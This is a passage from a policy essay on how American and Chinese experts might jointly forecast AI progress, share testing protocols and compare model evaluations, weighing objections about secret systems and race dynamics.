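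Suppose American and Chinese teams want to estimate how fast the leading Chinese developers will progress. Both expect better methods to make each chip three times as useful every year. The American team thinks export controls will limit growth in computing power to a doubling each year, while the Chinese team expects domestic chips to allow it to quadruple. After two years, the American team expects effective computing power to have grown 36-fold, and the Chinese team expects 144-fold. Since they disagree only about chips, the teams could publish both scenarios and agree on what each would mean for safety, without settling whether the controls will work. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model with its own chips, which will soon provide some evidence on that question.

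The experts could also include questions that will be settled within months, such as whether any released model will exceed a given test score by June. They could score each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a team that gave it 70 per cent scores 0.09 and a team that gave it 40 per cent scores 0.36. After a few dozen questions, officials would have some idea of which team to trust, although skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predictions about the next decade.

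Independent experts would probably do this better than officials, who might skew a forecast to support their government's position. But they would have to work from public information, and without contacts in both governments they could easily produce a report that nobody uses.

### What rivals could learn from each other's tests

Tests of hacking ability are among the most likely to teach a rival something dangerous. Bessent alleges that Chinese AI models help with cyberattacks, and Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. The two governments could avoid most of the danger by using public models and harmless tasks, but they would then learn less about the abilities that most worry them. The joint test would therefore best meet Bucknall and colleagues' standard if the governments used it to develop a shared testing protocol, which each could later apply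 to more dangerous abilities on its own.

Another objection is that both sides would leave out their secret systems. Unlike an underground explosion, a secret AI model doesn't have to send any signal across the border. A joint test can therefore help a government interpret the scores its rival chooses to report, but it cannot reveal a model the rival is hiding.

A joint forecast that put China only months behind the United States could speed up the race. A forecast of a wide gap might be no safer, since Washington could see it as proof that its chip controls work and tighten them. The experts could forecast only shared dangers, without ranking the two countries. But officials could still work out who was ahead from its assumptions about computing power, so the two governments might have to keep part of the forecast confidential.

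### Why some experts want only a modest exchange

Neither government has accepted a limit on AI that a joint finding could help set or monitor. In 1958 the experts at least knew their governments were considering a test ban. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The understanding on military decisions might one day need monitoring, but neither government has said how it would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

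A study is therefore most likely to be useful if it supports work the two sides have already begun. The incident channel needs agreed thresholds, and the exchange of testing practices would be more useful if both sides knew how far their methods differ. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments took this up, a shared test could become one of the requirements.

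Many specialists would be satisfied with less. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that the relationship can bear. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to talk regularly.

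Their caution is reasonable while the dialogue depends on trade negotiators who are also arguing about chips. The teams could still develop a common vocabulary in a modest exchange, beginning with incidents that are already public. Testing an open-weight model would require somewhat more of them, but could start with a few researchers and a hundred harmless tasks. A joint forecast should probably wait until the two sides have done some of this simpler work. Otherwise, they would be arguing about the future using scores they do not know how to compare.
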